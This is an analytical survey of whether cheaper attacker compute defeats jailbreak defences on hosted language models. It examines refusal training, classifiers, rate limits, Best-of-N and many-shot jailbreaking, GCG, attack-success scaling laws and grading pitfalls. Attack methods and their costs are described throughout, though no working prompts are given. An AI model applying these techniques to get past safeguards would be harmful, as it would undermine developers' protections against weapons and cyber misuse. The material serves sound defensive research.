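# Whether growing attacker compute defeats rate limits and jailbreak filters

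## The argument that more attacker compute defeats cost-raising defences

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Companies that sell access to large language models defend against jailbreaks by training the model to refuse, running automatic filters on inputs and outputs, and limiting or closing accounts. These measures make each attempt less likely to work or more expensive, but they don't make jailbreaks impossible. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, some people conclude that these defences will fail against anyone with a large enough budget. If they are right, a developer that releases a dangerous model behind such defences has only delayed its misuse.

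This matters most in biology and cyberattack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the first model that the company rates "Critical" in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In biology, OpenAI worries about a novice trying to make a known pathogen. At a higher level of capability, for which it is only beginning to prepare, it also worries about an expert working on a new one. OpenAI sells access to Astra to the general public, so an attacker must get past the defences around the model to use its dangerous abilities.

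### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on machines that the developer or its cloud partners control. Users send requests through a website or a programming interface, and every request passes through the developer's systems. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without the developer's limits or filters, so the argument about attacker compute concerns only hosted models.

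The innermost layer is post-training, which follows a model's initial training on bulk text and includes teaching it to refuse requests. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusal training.

A filter is a separate classifier, or a detector reading the model's internal signals, that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to guard its Claude models. A detector that uses very little compute scores every exchange while the model is still writing its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier that uses more compute also reads the exchange, and the system decides whether to stop the answer from a weighted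 combination of the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the detector passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The second figure matters commercially because developers need a low false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a filter wrongly blocks, and so can't simply block everything that mentions a virus.

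The outer layers act on the attacker rather than on single requests. A rate limit caps how many requests an account may send in a given time, and a ban closes the account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes staff investigating patterns of violations and responding with warnings or, in severe cases, stronger measures. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts that it assesses as higher risk, so an attacker who draws attention may find the next attempt harder. Developers can also use batch-level monitoring, which looks for patterns of attack across many requests or accounts. For biological misuse, OpenAI says it relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans to create meaningful friction". All of these layers can fairly be described as friction, and the argument from compute rests on that description.

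### The argument, step by step

An attempt, in what follows, is one request sent to the defended system as part of an attack.

1. Each attempt has some chance of success, however small.
2. An attacker can repeat attempts, or improve them.
3. The amount of computation that a dollar buys keeps growing.
4. Refusal training, filters, rate limits and bans lower the chance of success or raise the price of an attempt, but they never bring success to zero.
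5. Therefore these defences only delay a determined attacker.

The first two premises are partly a matter of arithmetic. If attempts at a given harmful request were independent and each had the same success probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in ten thousand, ten thousand attempts would produce a success 63% of the time, and fifty thousand would do so more than 99% of the time. Experiments test this by sending many variants of the same request. Researchers usually report the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), which is the share of harmful requests that the system answered at least once in N attempts each. On several models, the rise has looked close to a power law (multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor), with an exponent that sets how fast failures shrink as attempts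 grow. An average over requests can still hide some for which *p* is zero, and no number of attempts would succeed on those.

Adaptive attacks are more sophisticated than repetition. The attacker uses the system's earlier responses to choose the next attempt, which raises *p* itself. The evidence on this half of premise 2 comes from tests in which skilled people and automated tools attack a filtered system for hundreds or thousands of hours.

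Premise 3 supports the argument less than it seems to, although it looks like the safest of the four. Someone attacking a hosted model buys answers rather than computation, at the developer's price and through an account the developer can close. Cheaper chips help with whatever the attacker runs on their own hardware, but otherwise only to the extent that the developer passes on the saving. They also lower the developer's own costs. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, for language models trained to detect spam under attack, the share of training compute needed to reach a fixed level of robustness fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Spam detection is very different from refusing to help with a weapon, but the result points to what premise 3 leaves out, which is how fast the two sides' costs change relative to each other.

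Developers concede premise 4. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model based on deep learning. Theoretical arguments also support the premise. Quanta Magazine describes work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues on the gap that arises when a filter is smaller than the model it guards. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response* reports a claim by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite system of safeguards can guarantee complete protection.

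But the conclusion needs a stronger premise than "never zero". Ordinary encryption also fails against somebody who tries every key, and people rely on it because that would take more computation than anyone has. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), many real mechanisms are secure because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver, but a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours is not secure in this sense. The argument holds if jailbreak defences resemble the cluster case, which depends on how much computation it takes to break them.

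The conclusion also depends heavily on the word "only". *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the US policy group ARI, names three ways to hold off an attacker: make the attack difficult, expensive, or risky. A larger compute budget covers the expense and perhaps overcomes the difficulty, but it does not remove the risk of a police investigation. A delay also does more than postpone the attack if the developer uses it to find and fix the vulnerability, since the attacker then has to start again. This step of the argument depends on how much rate limits and bans add to the attacker's costs, and on how quickly developers fix vulnerabilities.

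Much of the confidence behind premise 4 comes from older research on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. More than a decade ago, researchers showed that small deliberate changes to a picture could make these programs label it wrongly. Others proposed defences, but Nasr and colleagues recount that even those published at top conferences regularly fell to variants of known, simple attacks once somebody adapted the attack to the defence. The same team then attacked 12 recent defences for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. This record is good reason to distrust a defence that has been tested only against a fixed list of old attacks, but it is weaker support for the claim about compute. The attacks on image defences needed little computation, and they succeeded because a person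 understood the defence and wrote code to suit it. Automatic attacks of this kind have not worked as well on language models; Nasr and colleagues describe the existing ones as slow, resource-intensive and routinely worse than expert humans. They also deliberately gave their attackers ample computation, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take.

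### Four things "defeated" can mean

Whether a filter has been defeated depends on what one counts as defeat, and in June 2026 that question became a matter of government policy. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with filters against cyber misuse. Three days later the US government put export controls on the model, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the filters. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended the model for all users, trained a new filter, and restored access on 1 July.

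The loosest standard for a jailbreak is one harmful answer. It is unclear whether the Amazon report meets that standard, because Anthropic found that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. That month, an Anthropic spokesperson also told SecurityWeek that screenshots from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. A company has an obvious interest in a narrow definition, but the significance of one answer does differ by field. In biology, OpenAI is less concerned about a single response slipping past one layer of defence, since it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. In cybersecurity, a single answer can be all an attacker needs. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks allows a higher rating when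 one output is grave enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

A universal jailbreak is more serious because it works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker can find it once and reuse it. The effort of finding it is spread over every later request, which is why developers aim most of their testing at universal jailbreaks. Testers define "universal" differently. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, count a method as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a method that answers all eight of their test questions with at least half the detail an undefended model would give. Nobody found one against their final system in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts working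 outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks against an earlier version, which lacked the detector inside the model, using substantial effort and automated tools.

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI priced universal jailbreaks for four models. A random search through combinations of publicly known tricks found one for xAI's Grok 4.5 for about $58 and one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for $278. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the study gives only a lower bound on the cost for those two. All four models faced the same attacker with the same tools, yet the costs differed by more than a hundredfold. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that compute defeats any defence, at least at this scale of spending. However, the study left out attacks that learn from the target's responses, which a well-funded attacker would use. The importance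 of a given cost also depends on the attacker, because a sum that is trivial for a state programme may be out of reach for a lone novice.

Finally, a jailbreak may stop working once the developer responds. Within three weeks, Anthropic had a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. To learn of jailbreaks early, Anthropic pays bounties for universal ones and hires outside firms to watch forums and black markets. But a developer cannot fix a jailbreak it has not noticed, and an attacker may have reason to keep one secret. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* presents a simple model in which attackers benefit from waiting when jailbreaks last a long time and AI capabilities improve quickly. In this model, at roughly the current pace of improvement, a strategic attacker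 might hold back a good jailbreak for months or years. The model relies on assumptions about how long jailbreaks survive, and it is not evidence that anyone is doing this.

The five-step argument is most convincing when used to show that an attacker can get one harmful answer, and least convincing when used to show that the defences will stay broken, because none of its premises cover what the developer does next.

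### What an attacker spends

"Attacker compute" loosely refers to at least five resources: attempts, money, expert hours, accounts, and computation on the attacker's own machines. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), an OpenAI paper, measures it by prompt length for one attack and by number of queries for another. The success an attacker gets from a given amount of computation also depends on the kind of attack. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four kinds and finds that those that rewrite prompts use computation more efficiently than those that rely on mathematical optimisation.

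Falling compute prices most directly help attackers do more computation on their own machines. There they can run an open-weight model to write and vary prompts, or practise on a similar system, without the target's developer seeing any of it. Cheaper compute helps less with attempts on the target itself. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known automated attack, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to tune a suffix of 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An attacker using rented hardware can pay to run that many queries, but sending them to a hosted model would hit the rate limit and raise a conspicuous number of flags.

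An attacker can buy attempts up to the limit on each account, but then needs more accounts, and extra processors do not help to obtain or keep them. New accounts cost money and must pass whatever checks the developer makes at sign-up, and the attacker loses a banned account along with any standing it had built up. Attackers can also steal accounts, which is why Anthropic's contractors watch for leaked credentials and OpenAI includes compromised identities of trusted users in its threat model.

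Expert hours may be the scarcest of the five. When Timm and colleagues replaced random search with expert-guided combinations, the share of candidates that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither method found any against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Compute can replace expertise to the extent that AI models can do the experts' work. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model. More capable attackers succeeded more often, but for a fixed target the success rate depended on the gap in ability between the two models. The paper therefore forecasts that any attacker whose ability stays fixed, including a human, will become less effective as targets improve. An attacker who wants to replace expertise with compute therefore has to keep switching to better models, because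 running more copies of an old one will not close the gap in ability.

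## Measuring how attack success rises with the number of attempts

Attempts are the easiest of the attacker's resources to count, and most published curves put them on the horizontal axis. Researchers choose a fixed set of harmful requests, send the target many versions of each, grade the answers, and plot ASR@N against N. A request counts as broken after one success, so ASR@N can be high even when the model refuses almost every time.

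Researchers can use one set of stored answers per request to estimate attack success at different values of *N*. If *k* of the *M* stored answers to a request are harmful, the chance that a random batch of *N* contains at least one harmful answer is 1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*)/C(*M*, *N*), where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to pick *y* items from *x*. With two harmful answers in 100, a batch of ten would include at least one about 19% of the time. Averaging this chance over all the requests gives the curve up to *N* = *M*.

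Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Depth, Not Breadth* and warn that it describes a real attacker only if the stored attempts differ from one another. Their own hundred attempts at one attack had all been the same, because they sent an identical prompt each time with the randomness in the model's answers turned off. They now recommend checking what share of the answers are distinct.

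### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The best-known curve comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The attack makes random surface changes to a harmful request while keeping it readable, sends it, and repeats until the model complies or the budget runs out. It needs no knowledge of the model's internals, and it is not adaptive because it doesn't use failed attempts to choose later ones.

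The team used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing whether models refuse. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers read every answer it marked as harmful. They counted an answer as a success if it contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete. They describe most successes as comprehensive.

When the team sent each request once, unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. The results were very different when the team made thousands of varied attempts. For images and audio, the team varied how the request looked or sounded.

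| Model | Text, 10,000 attempts | Images, 7,200 attempts | Audio, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | no audio input |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

With 100 text attempts per request, the attack already had a success rate of 50% on GPT-4o, at a cost of $9, and 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the text successes came within the first 100 attempts. On the Gemini models only 22% to 30% did, so a large budget made more difference there. Hughes and colleagues reported similar success against o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, in the version they published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

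For most models the results fitted a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = *a* N^(−*b*)

The left-hand side is zero when the attack has broken every request, and it grows as the success rate falls. Once the attack has broken most requests, the left-hand side roughly equals the share still unbroken. At 89% success, for example, it is 0.12 and the unbroken share is 0.11. The constant *a* sets where the curve starts, and the exponent *b* sets how fast the left-hand side shrinks as attempts increase. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the relation is a straight line with slope −*b*.

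Hughes and colleagues found similar exponents for many of the models, but the starting points varied widely. The success rates above give a rough estimate of *b*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 41% at 100 attempts to 78% at 10,000 implies an exponent of about 0.28, and GPT-4o's rise from 50% to 89% implies about 0.39. Each estimate uses only two points, so a fit to the whole curve could differ somewhat. At those exponents, halving the left-hand side takes about twelve times as many attempts on Claude and six times as many on GPT-4o. The team also fitted the law to only the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the final success rates. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average and tended to be too low where the final rate was high.

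Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, was an exception, as its failures fell faster than any power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the attack breaking every request within the budget, which left no very resistant requests to slow the curve. GPT-4o's curve also bent slightly in the attacker's favour. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran up to 10,000 attempts per request on small open-weight models and argued that the exponent drifts as N grows, even where the curve looks straight. The power law fits Hughes and colleagues' measurements well for most of their models, but its exponent may change outside the range they tested.

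A success in this experiment is also less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak. When the team resent successful text prompts, they got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. Each prompt also carried one specific request, so the attacker has to start the search again for the next one. An ASR of 89% therefore means that the search, run separately for each request, got at least one harmful answer for 89% of them.

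The success came mostly from varying the prompt, and much less from randomness in the model's answers. Sending 500 varied text prompts per request succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as sending the unaltered request 500 times, depending on the model. Setting the models' randomness to its minimum lowered text success by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

Another well-known power law relates attack success to prompt length. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) describes an attack that fills a single long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then puts the real request at the end. Language models pick up patterns from examples in a prompt, in this case the pattern of complying. On Claude 2.0, the attack had no effect with five examples but worked consistently with 256. For requests about weapons,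 disinformation and similar misuse, the success rate was still rising at prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens.

To fit a curve, the team took the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer and averaged it over requests, instead of grading sampled answers. This average followed *C* *n*^(−*α*) + *K*, where *n* is the number of examples in the prompt, *α* is the exponent and *K* is a floor that may be zero. The method can detect an attacker's progress long before a harmful answer is likely enough to appear in a sample. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same kind of power law for Llama 3.1 8B.

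Anil and colleagues tracked the curve while training models to be helpful and harmless. The most important result for defence is that this post-training raised *C* but did not lower *α*, so the line on the logarithmic chart moved up without becoming flatter. They then trained models specifically to resist the attack, using prompts with up to ten examples, and again only *C* changed. A model with more refusal training needed a longer prompt, but adding examples helped the attacker as much as before.

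Such a shift can still greatly increase the number of examples an attacker needs. If *K* is zero, multiplying *C* by some factor multiplies the number of examples needed by that factor raised to the power 1/*α*. If *α* is 0.5, doubling *C* quadruples the number. A developer who caps prompt length could in principle push the number past the cap, and Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a deployed model. They doubt that it would last, because an attacker can combine the long prompt with another jailbreak and undo the shift. They also found higher exponents in larger models, which learn faster from examples. In a limited test of a defence that involved no training, placing warning text before and after a prompt with 205 examples cut attack success on one category of requests from 61% to 2%.

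One power law concerns prompt length and the other concerns the number of attempts, and confusing them would be a serious mistake for someone judging a defence. A prompt with 256 examples is one attempt. It uses one request under a rate limit, gives a filter one long input to inspect, and can be no longer than the model accepts. Ten thousand attempts use ten thousand requests, each of which may raise a flag. The two exponents also can't be compared directly, because Hughes and colleagues took the logarithm of an average success rate, whereas Anil and colleagues averaged the logarithms of probabilities. The result on post-training is about prompt length, so it does not show that refusal training leaves the slope unchanged when the attacker adds attempts.

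An attacker can put a many-shot prefix in front of varied requests. When Hughes and colleagues did this, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274.

### Newer models

Developers have since retired the hosted models in these two studies, so their success rates are historical. No public curve of attack success over thousands of attempts per request appears to exist for the frontier models of 2026.

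The more recent measurements over many attempts cover smaller or older models. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Random text changes of the kind Hughes and colleagues used succeeded on about 90% of the requests for both models. The team also tested a model trained to write jailbreaks. On GPT-4.1-mini, it did better than random changes on the first attempt but had fallen behind by the fifteenth and was well behind at 1,000, so a test with only a few attempts would have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order.

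*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) comes closest to providing a curve of attack success against attempts for current models. Franco tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. In the most successful attack, a second AI model rewrote each request based on the target's replies, for up to three rounds. It worked on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8, 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.8% for Fable 5.1. On both Fable models, about half the successes came in the first round. Franco concludes that more compute brings the attacker diminishing returns.

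That may be right, but three rounds are too few to show it. More than half of Hughes and colleagues' successes on Claude and GPT models also came early, within the first 100 attempts, but success rates kept rising up to 10,000 attempts.

Franco also tried six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, on every request. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 worked on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. These very low rates suggest that simple disguises have become much less effective. But if the 0.17% success rate on Opus 4.8 applied equally to every request and the attempts were independent, a thousand attempts per request would break about 82% of the requests. The real figure is probably much lower, because some requests are far harder than others and a fixed disguise offers little variety, but six attempts per request are too few to confirm this.

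### Errors in grading

An attack can look successful because the grader is lenient. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B a hundred times each, without a jailbreak. A grader that only looked for stock refusal phrases put ASR@100 at 100%. A trained classifier put it at 80%, and a language model instructed to check whether the answers were specific and convincing put it at 50%. One of the researchers read the answers and informally estimated it at about 42%. Some answers that passed the phrase test were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

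The same team found an even larger gap for attacks that translate the request into a less common language. These attacks scored 96.0% on the phrase test and 2.7% with the stricter language model. In a sample of 50 answers, 31 only translated the request back into English.

An answer that addresses the request may still be of little use. Zhang and colleagues graded their successes a second time and kept only answers with details that someone could act on. For one attack on three open-weight models, the number of requests out of 100 for which the attack succeeded fell from 67 to 24, from 22 to 8, and from 15 to 1. The stricter count is more relevant to real misuse.

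The choice of grader has an especially large effect near the top of the curve. On Llama 3.1 8B, Feng and colleagues measured an ASR@1000 of 97.6% with one grader and 88.0% with another, for the same attack. That leaves 2.4% of requests unbroken under the first grader and 12.0% under the second. A power law describes how this remainder shrinks, so a small difference in the success rate can change the fitted curve a great deal.

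False positives also accumulate. Suppose a grader wrongly passes one useless answer in a thousand and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false success on a request is then about 10% over 100 attempts, 63% over 1,000, and nearly 100% over 10,000. A model that never gave a harmful answer would produce a rising curve much like that of a vulnerable one. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by discarding answers of 50 words or fewer and near-copies of the request, and by reading the remaining successes themselves.

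Correcting the grader's errors afterwards can instead make the curve understate attack success. The attack stops when the grader reports a success. If a person later overrules the grader, the request counts as unbroken, although the attacker never made the remaining attempts. Hughes and colleagues think this explains why success on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off at large N. A plateau in hand-corrected results is weak evidence that a model will never answer some requests, unless the researchers resumed the attack after each correction.

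Using several graders helps, but the measured success rate depends on how their votes are combined. Franco had five AI models from different companies re-grade every apparent success and required four of them to agree. Individually, the models rated between 20.0% and 66.5% of the same answers as harmful. The success rate on Opus 4.8, averaged over two kinds of attack, would have been 10.4% if one vote had been enough and 1.4% if all five had been required. Graders can also miss real successes. When Franco read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks, roughly a fifth opened with what looked like a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content anyway, so a grader that read only the first lines would have marked them as safe.

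### Easy requests and missing filters

The curve also depends on which requests the researchers chose. If the requests are too easy, the attack soon succeeds on all of them, and the curve can't be used to judge how it would do on harder ones. This appears to have happened with Llama 3 8B. Feng and colleagues stress that their fitted values apply to a particular set of requests, attack and grader, and would change with a different set.

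Averages can hide large differences between subjects too. Across the same two kinds of attack, Franco's success rate on Fable 5.1 was 45.6% for requests about psychological manipulation and 1.2% for cybersecurity. Someone worried about cyberattacks would learn little from a combined figure. HarmBench also covers many subjects. Hughes and colleagues needed only one relevant answer per request, a much lower bar than Anthropic's eight-question test for universal jailbreaks.

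Most of these experiments also left out the filters that surround a deployed model. Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. That is fair for an optional filter, but developers can also run filters that customers cannot disable. The team did test two defended versions of Llama models. Success at 10,000 attempts was 52% against one that used circuit breaking, which disrupts harmful processing inside the model. It was 67% against Cygnet, a commercial system that adds undisclosed defences, after the team adjusted the system's instructions. Franco did not model deployed filters or monitoring, and says they would lower real-world success.

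The experiments also assume that the attacker can keep making attempts. At 10,000 attempts for each of 159 requests, a full run takes up to 1.59 million attempts on a single model. The resulting curves mainly measure how well post-training resists repeated attempts when nobody intervenes.

The share of attempts that a defence stops, which developers often report, is no substitute for ASR@N. Zhang and colleagues compared two defences on the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B. One prompted the model to judge each request before answering it, and stopped 99.8% of attempts. The other used a separate classifier and stopped 95.6%. After 100 attempts per request, however, the attacker had broken 12 of the 100 requests under the first defence and 10 under the second.

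## Explaining the curve and forecasting larger budgets

Zhang and colleagues' classifier let through far more attempts than their prompted defence, yet attackers succeeded on fewer requests against it. The most likely reason is that most of the successful attempts were on the same few requests. The growth of ASR@N depends on how the probability of success varies across requests, and an average over attempts hides this variation. The variation also explains why attack success has appeared to follow a power law, and testers can use it to estimate from a small test what a larger budget would achieve.

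### From one request to the average

If attempts on one harmful request are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*. This chance falls exponentially with *N* and is close to e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small. With *p* at one in a thousand, it is 37% after 1,000 attempts, 0.7% after 5,000 and 0.005% after 10,000. A power law falls much more slowly. With an exponent of 0.4, the failure rate after 10,000 attempts is still 40% of the rate after 1,000.

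Schaeffer and colleagues asked why the average follows a power law if every request breaks exponentially fast. When they plotted each request in the Best-of-N data separately, the individual curves did fall exponentially on every model. They found the same combination of exponential individual curves and a power-law average in small language models attempting 128 mathematics problems, so the pattern isn't limited to jailbreaks.

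Their answer is that the average mixes requests with very different values of *p*. Three requests are enough to see the effect:

| Attempts | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.00001 | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0.01% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

A request's chance of having broken rises from 5% to 95% as the number of attempts grows about sixtyfold. The average across requests needs a much larger increase in attempts to rise as far, because different requests break at different points. After *N* attempts, the unbroken requests are roughly those whose chance of breaking on a single attempt, *p*, is below 1/*N*. The failure curve therefore shows roughly how many requests fall below this threshold as *N* grows.

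A power law appears when the share of requests with *p* below some small value *x* shrinks in proportion to *x*^*b*. If *b* is 0.4 and half the requests have *p* below 0.01, then 20% have *p* below 0.001, 8% below 0.0001 and 3% below 0.00001. Equivalently, the density of requests near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1). Averaging the failure probability over that density gives

1 − ASR@N ≈ *C* ∫ e^(−*pN*) *p*^(*b*−1) d*p* = *C* Γ(*b*) *N*^(−*b*)

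where *C* is a constant and Γ is the gamma function, which is just a fixed number once *b* is known. The left-hand side is nearly the same as −log(ASR@N), the quantity that Hughes and colleagues plotted, once most requests have broken. Schaeffer and colleagues proved the result in both directions. This density near zero produces a power law with exponent *b*, and a power law at large *N* implies, under mild conditions, this density near zero. Their fits to the text attacks gave exponents from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini.

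Schaeffer and colleagues can only conjecture why requests are spread out in this way. They suggest that benchmark builders choose problems with a range of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat line. If they are right, the exponent partly reflects how benchmark builders chose the requests, and it may not carry over to the requests a real attacker cares about.

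The derivation also implies that a slow power law is only limited reassurance, because the power law describes how many requests on a list remain unbroken. For any single request, the chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts, so an attacker who wants one particular answer will probably succeed after a few times 1/*p* attempts. For a developer worried about one specific harm, the value of *p* for that harm matters more than the slope of the average curve.

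### Shift, slope and ceiling

The simplest defence lowers every *p* by the same factor. For example, a filter that stops nine out of ten otherwise successful attempts, whatever the request, divides every *p* by ten. When *p* is small, success depends only on the product *pN*, so the attacker then needs ten times as many attempts to reach the same ASR. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the curve shifts sideways and keeps its slope. This is a one-time gain, because an attacker whose budget grows tenfold, at the same price per attempt, returns to the original ASR.

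A defence that reduces the exponent is worth much more against a growing budget:

| Exponent | Increase in attempts needed to halve the failures | Failures left after ten times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 40% |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 56% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 79% |

To lower the exponent, a defence has to make the hardest requests disproportionately harder. Squaring every *p*, for example, would turn 0.1 into 0.01 but 0.001 into 0.000001, and would halve the exponent. Two layers of defence would do this if each failed with probability *p* on a given request and their failures were independent. Real layers probably achieve less, because a disguise that gets past one may well get past the other.

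Some evidence suggests that post-training changes both the position and the spread. Biroli modelled the success probabilities of five small open-weight models by assuming that the logarithm of *p* roughly follows a bell curve across requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the typical *p* was about 49% before the model was trained to follow instructions and refuse, and about 1.2% afterwards. One standard deviation corresponded to a factor of 1.4 before this training and 5.8 after. This differs from Anil and colleagues' finding that post-training left the exponent unchanged when the attacker lengthened the prompt. The comparison is rough because Biroli tuned the strength of the attack separately for each model and used a lenient grader. A person who checked a sample from a related model judged only 14% of that grader's positives to be harmful.

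Biroli concludes that a wide spread hurts the defender at small budgets, because some requests become easy, and helps at large ones, because a few become extremely hard. This would be a bad trade for a developer if the dangerous requests were among the easy ones.

Requests with *p* exactly zero limit attack success. If they make up a tenth of all requests, ASR@N can approach 90% but never pass it. Feng and colleagues add a term for these requests to their model and suggest that hard refusals or filters might produce the zeros. However, *p* always depends on the attack. A filter that ignores capitalization would reduce *p* to zero for an attack that only changes capitalization, but an attacker who paraphrased the request might still succeed.

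No finite test can distinguish a success probability of zero from a very small one. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that *p*, the probability of success per attempt, is below about 3/*n*. A request with a *p* of one in 100,000 would survive 10,000 attempts about 90% of the time. When Hughes and colleagues stopped at 10,000 attempts, 22% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet were still unbroken, and it is unclear from the data whether those requests would have broken at 100,000 attempts or never. Ruling out a *p* of one in a million takes about three million failed attempts. To show that *p* is zero, a developer needs an argument about how the defence works.

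### When the curve turns exponential

The opposite case is a set of requests in which none has *p* near zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derived a formula that covers this case as well as the power law. For a large number of attempts *k*,

1 − ASR@k ≈ *C* *k*^(−*ν*) e^(−*μk*)

*μ* depends on the most resistant requests. If *p*_min is the lower limit of the requests' success probabilities, then *μ* equals −log(1 − *p*_min), which is close to *p*_min when *p*_min is small. The exponent *ν* measures how rare requests near that limit are. If some requests have success probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, *μ* is zero, the exponential factor disappears, and the formula reduces to Schaeffer and colleagues' power law. If even the most resistant request has some minimum chance of success, the exponential factor eventually dominates.

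With *ν* at 0.4 and *μ* at 0.001, going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts cuts the failures to 0.005% of their earlier level, compared with 40% under the power law alone.

Halder and colleagues tested this by adding attack strings to harmful requests and sampling many answers to each. They found the strings with GCG and AutoDAN, another automated attack. Without a string, success grew along the slow power law. When they added one, failures on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, fell much faster than a power law predicts. A stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to the power law even under attack. They conclude that the form of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. In their account, a strong attack on a weak model leaves no request with a near-zero chance of success, but it barely affects some requests on a stronger model.

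That is only one comparison between two models, and a straight line over the tested range doesn't prove that *μ* is zero. If *μ* were 0.00001, the exponential factor would still be hard to see after several thousand attempts but would dominate at around 100,000.

Biroli instead attributes the exponential turn to the limited number of requests. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the attacker has broken nearly all the others, the remaining failures come from that one and shrink exponentially. In the three-request table above, for example, average failure would drop from 12% to about 0.0015% at a million attempts. Biroli tested the idea by drawing random subsets from 400 requests. Each subset followed the slower curve until its hardest request accounted for most of the remaining failures, and larger subsets stayed on that curve for longer.

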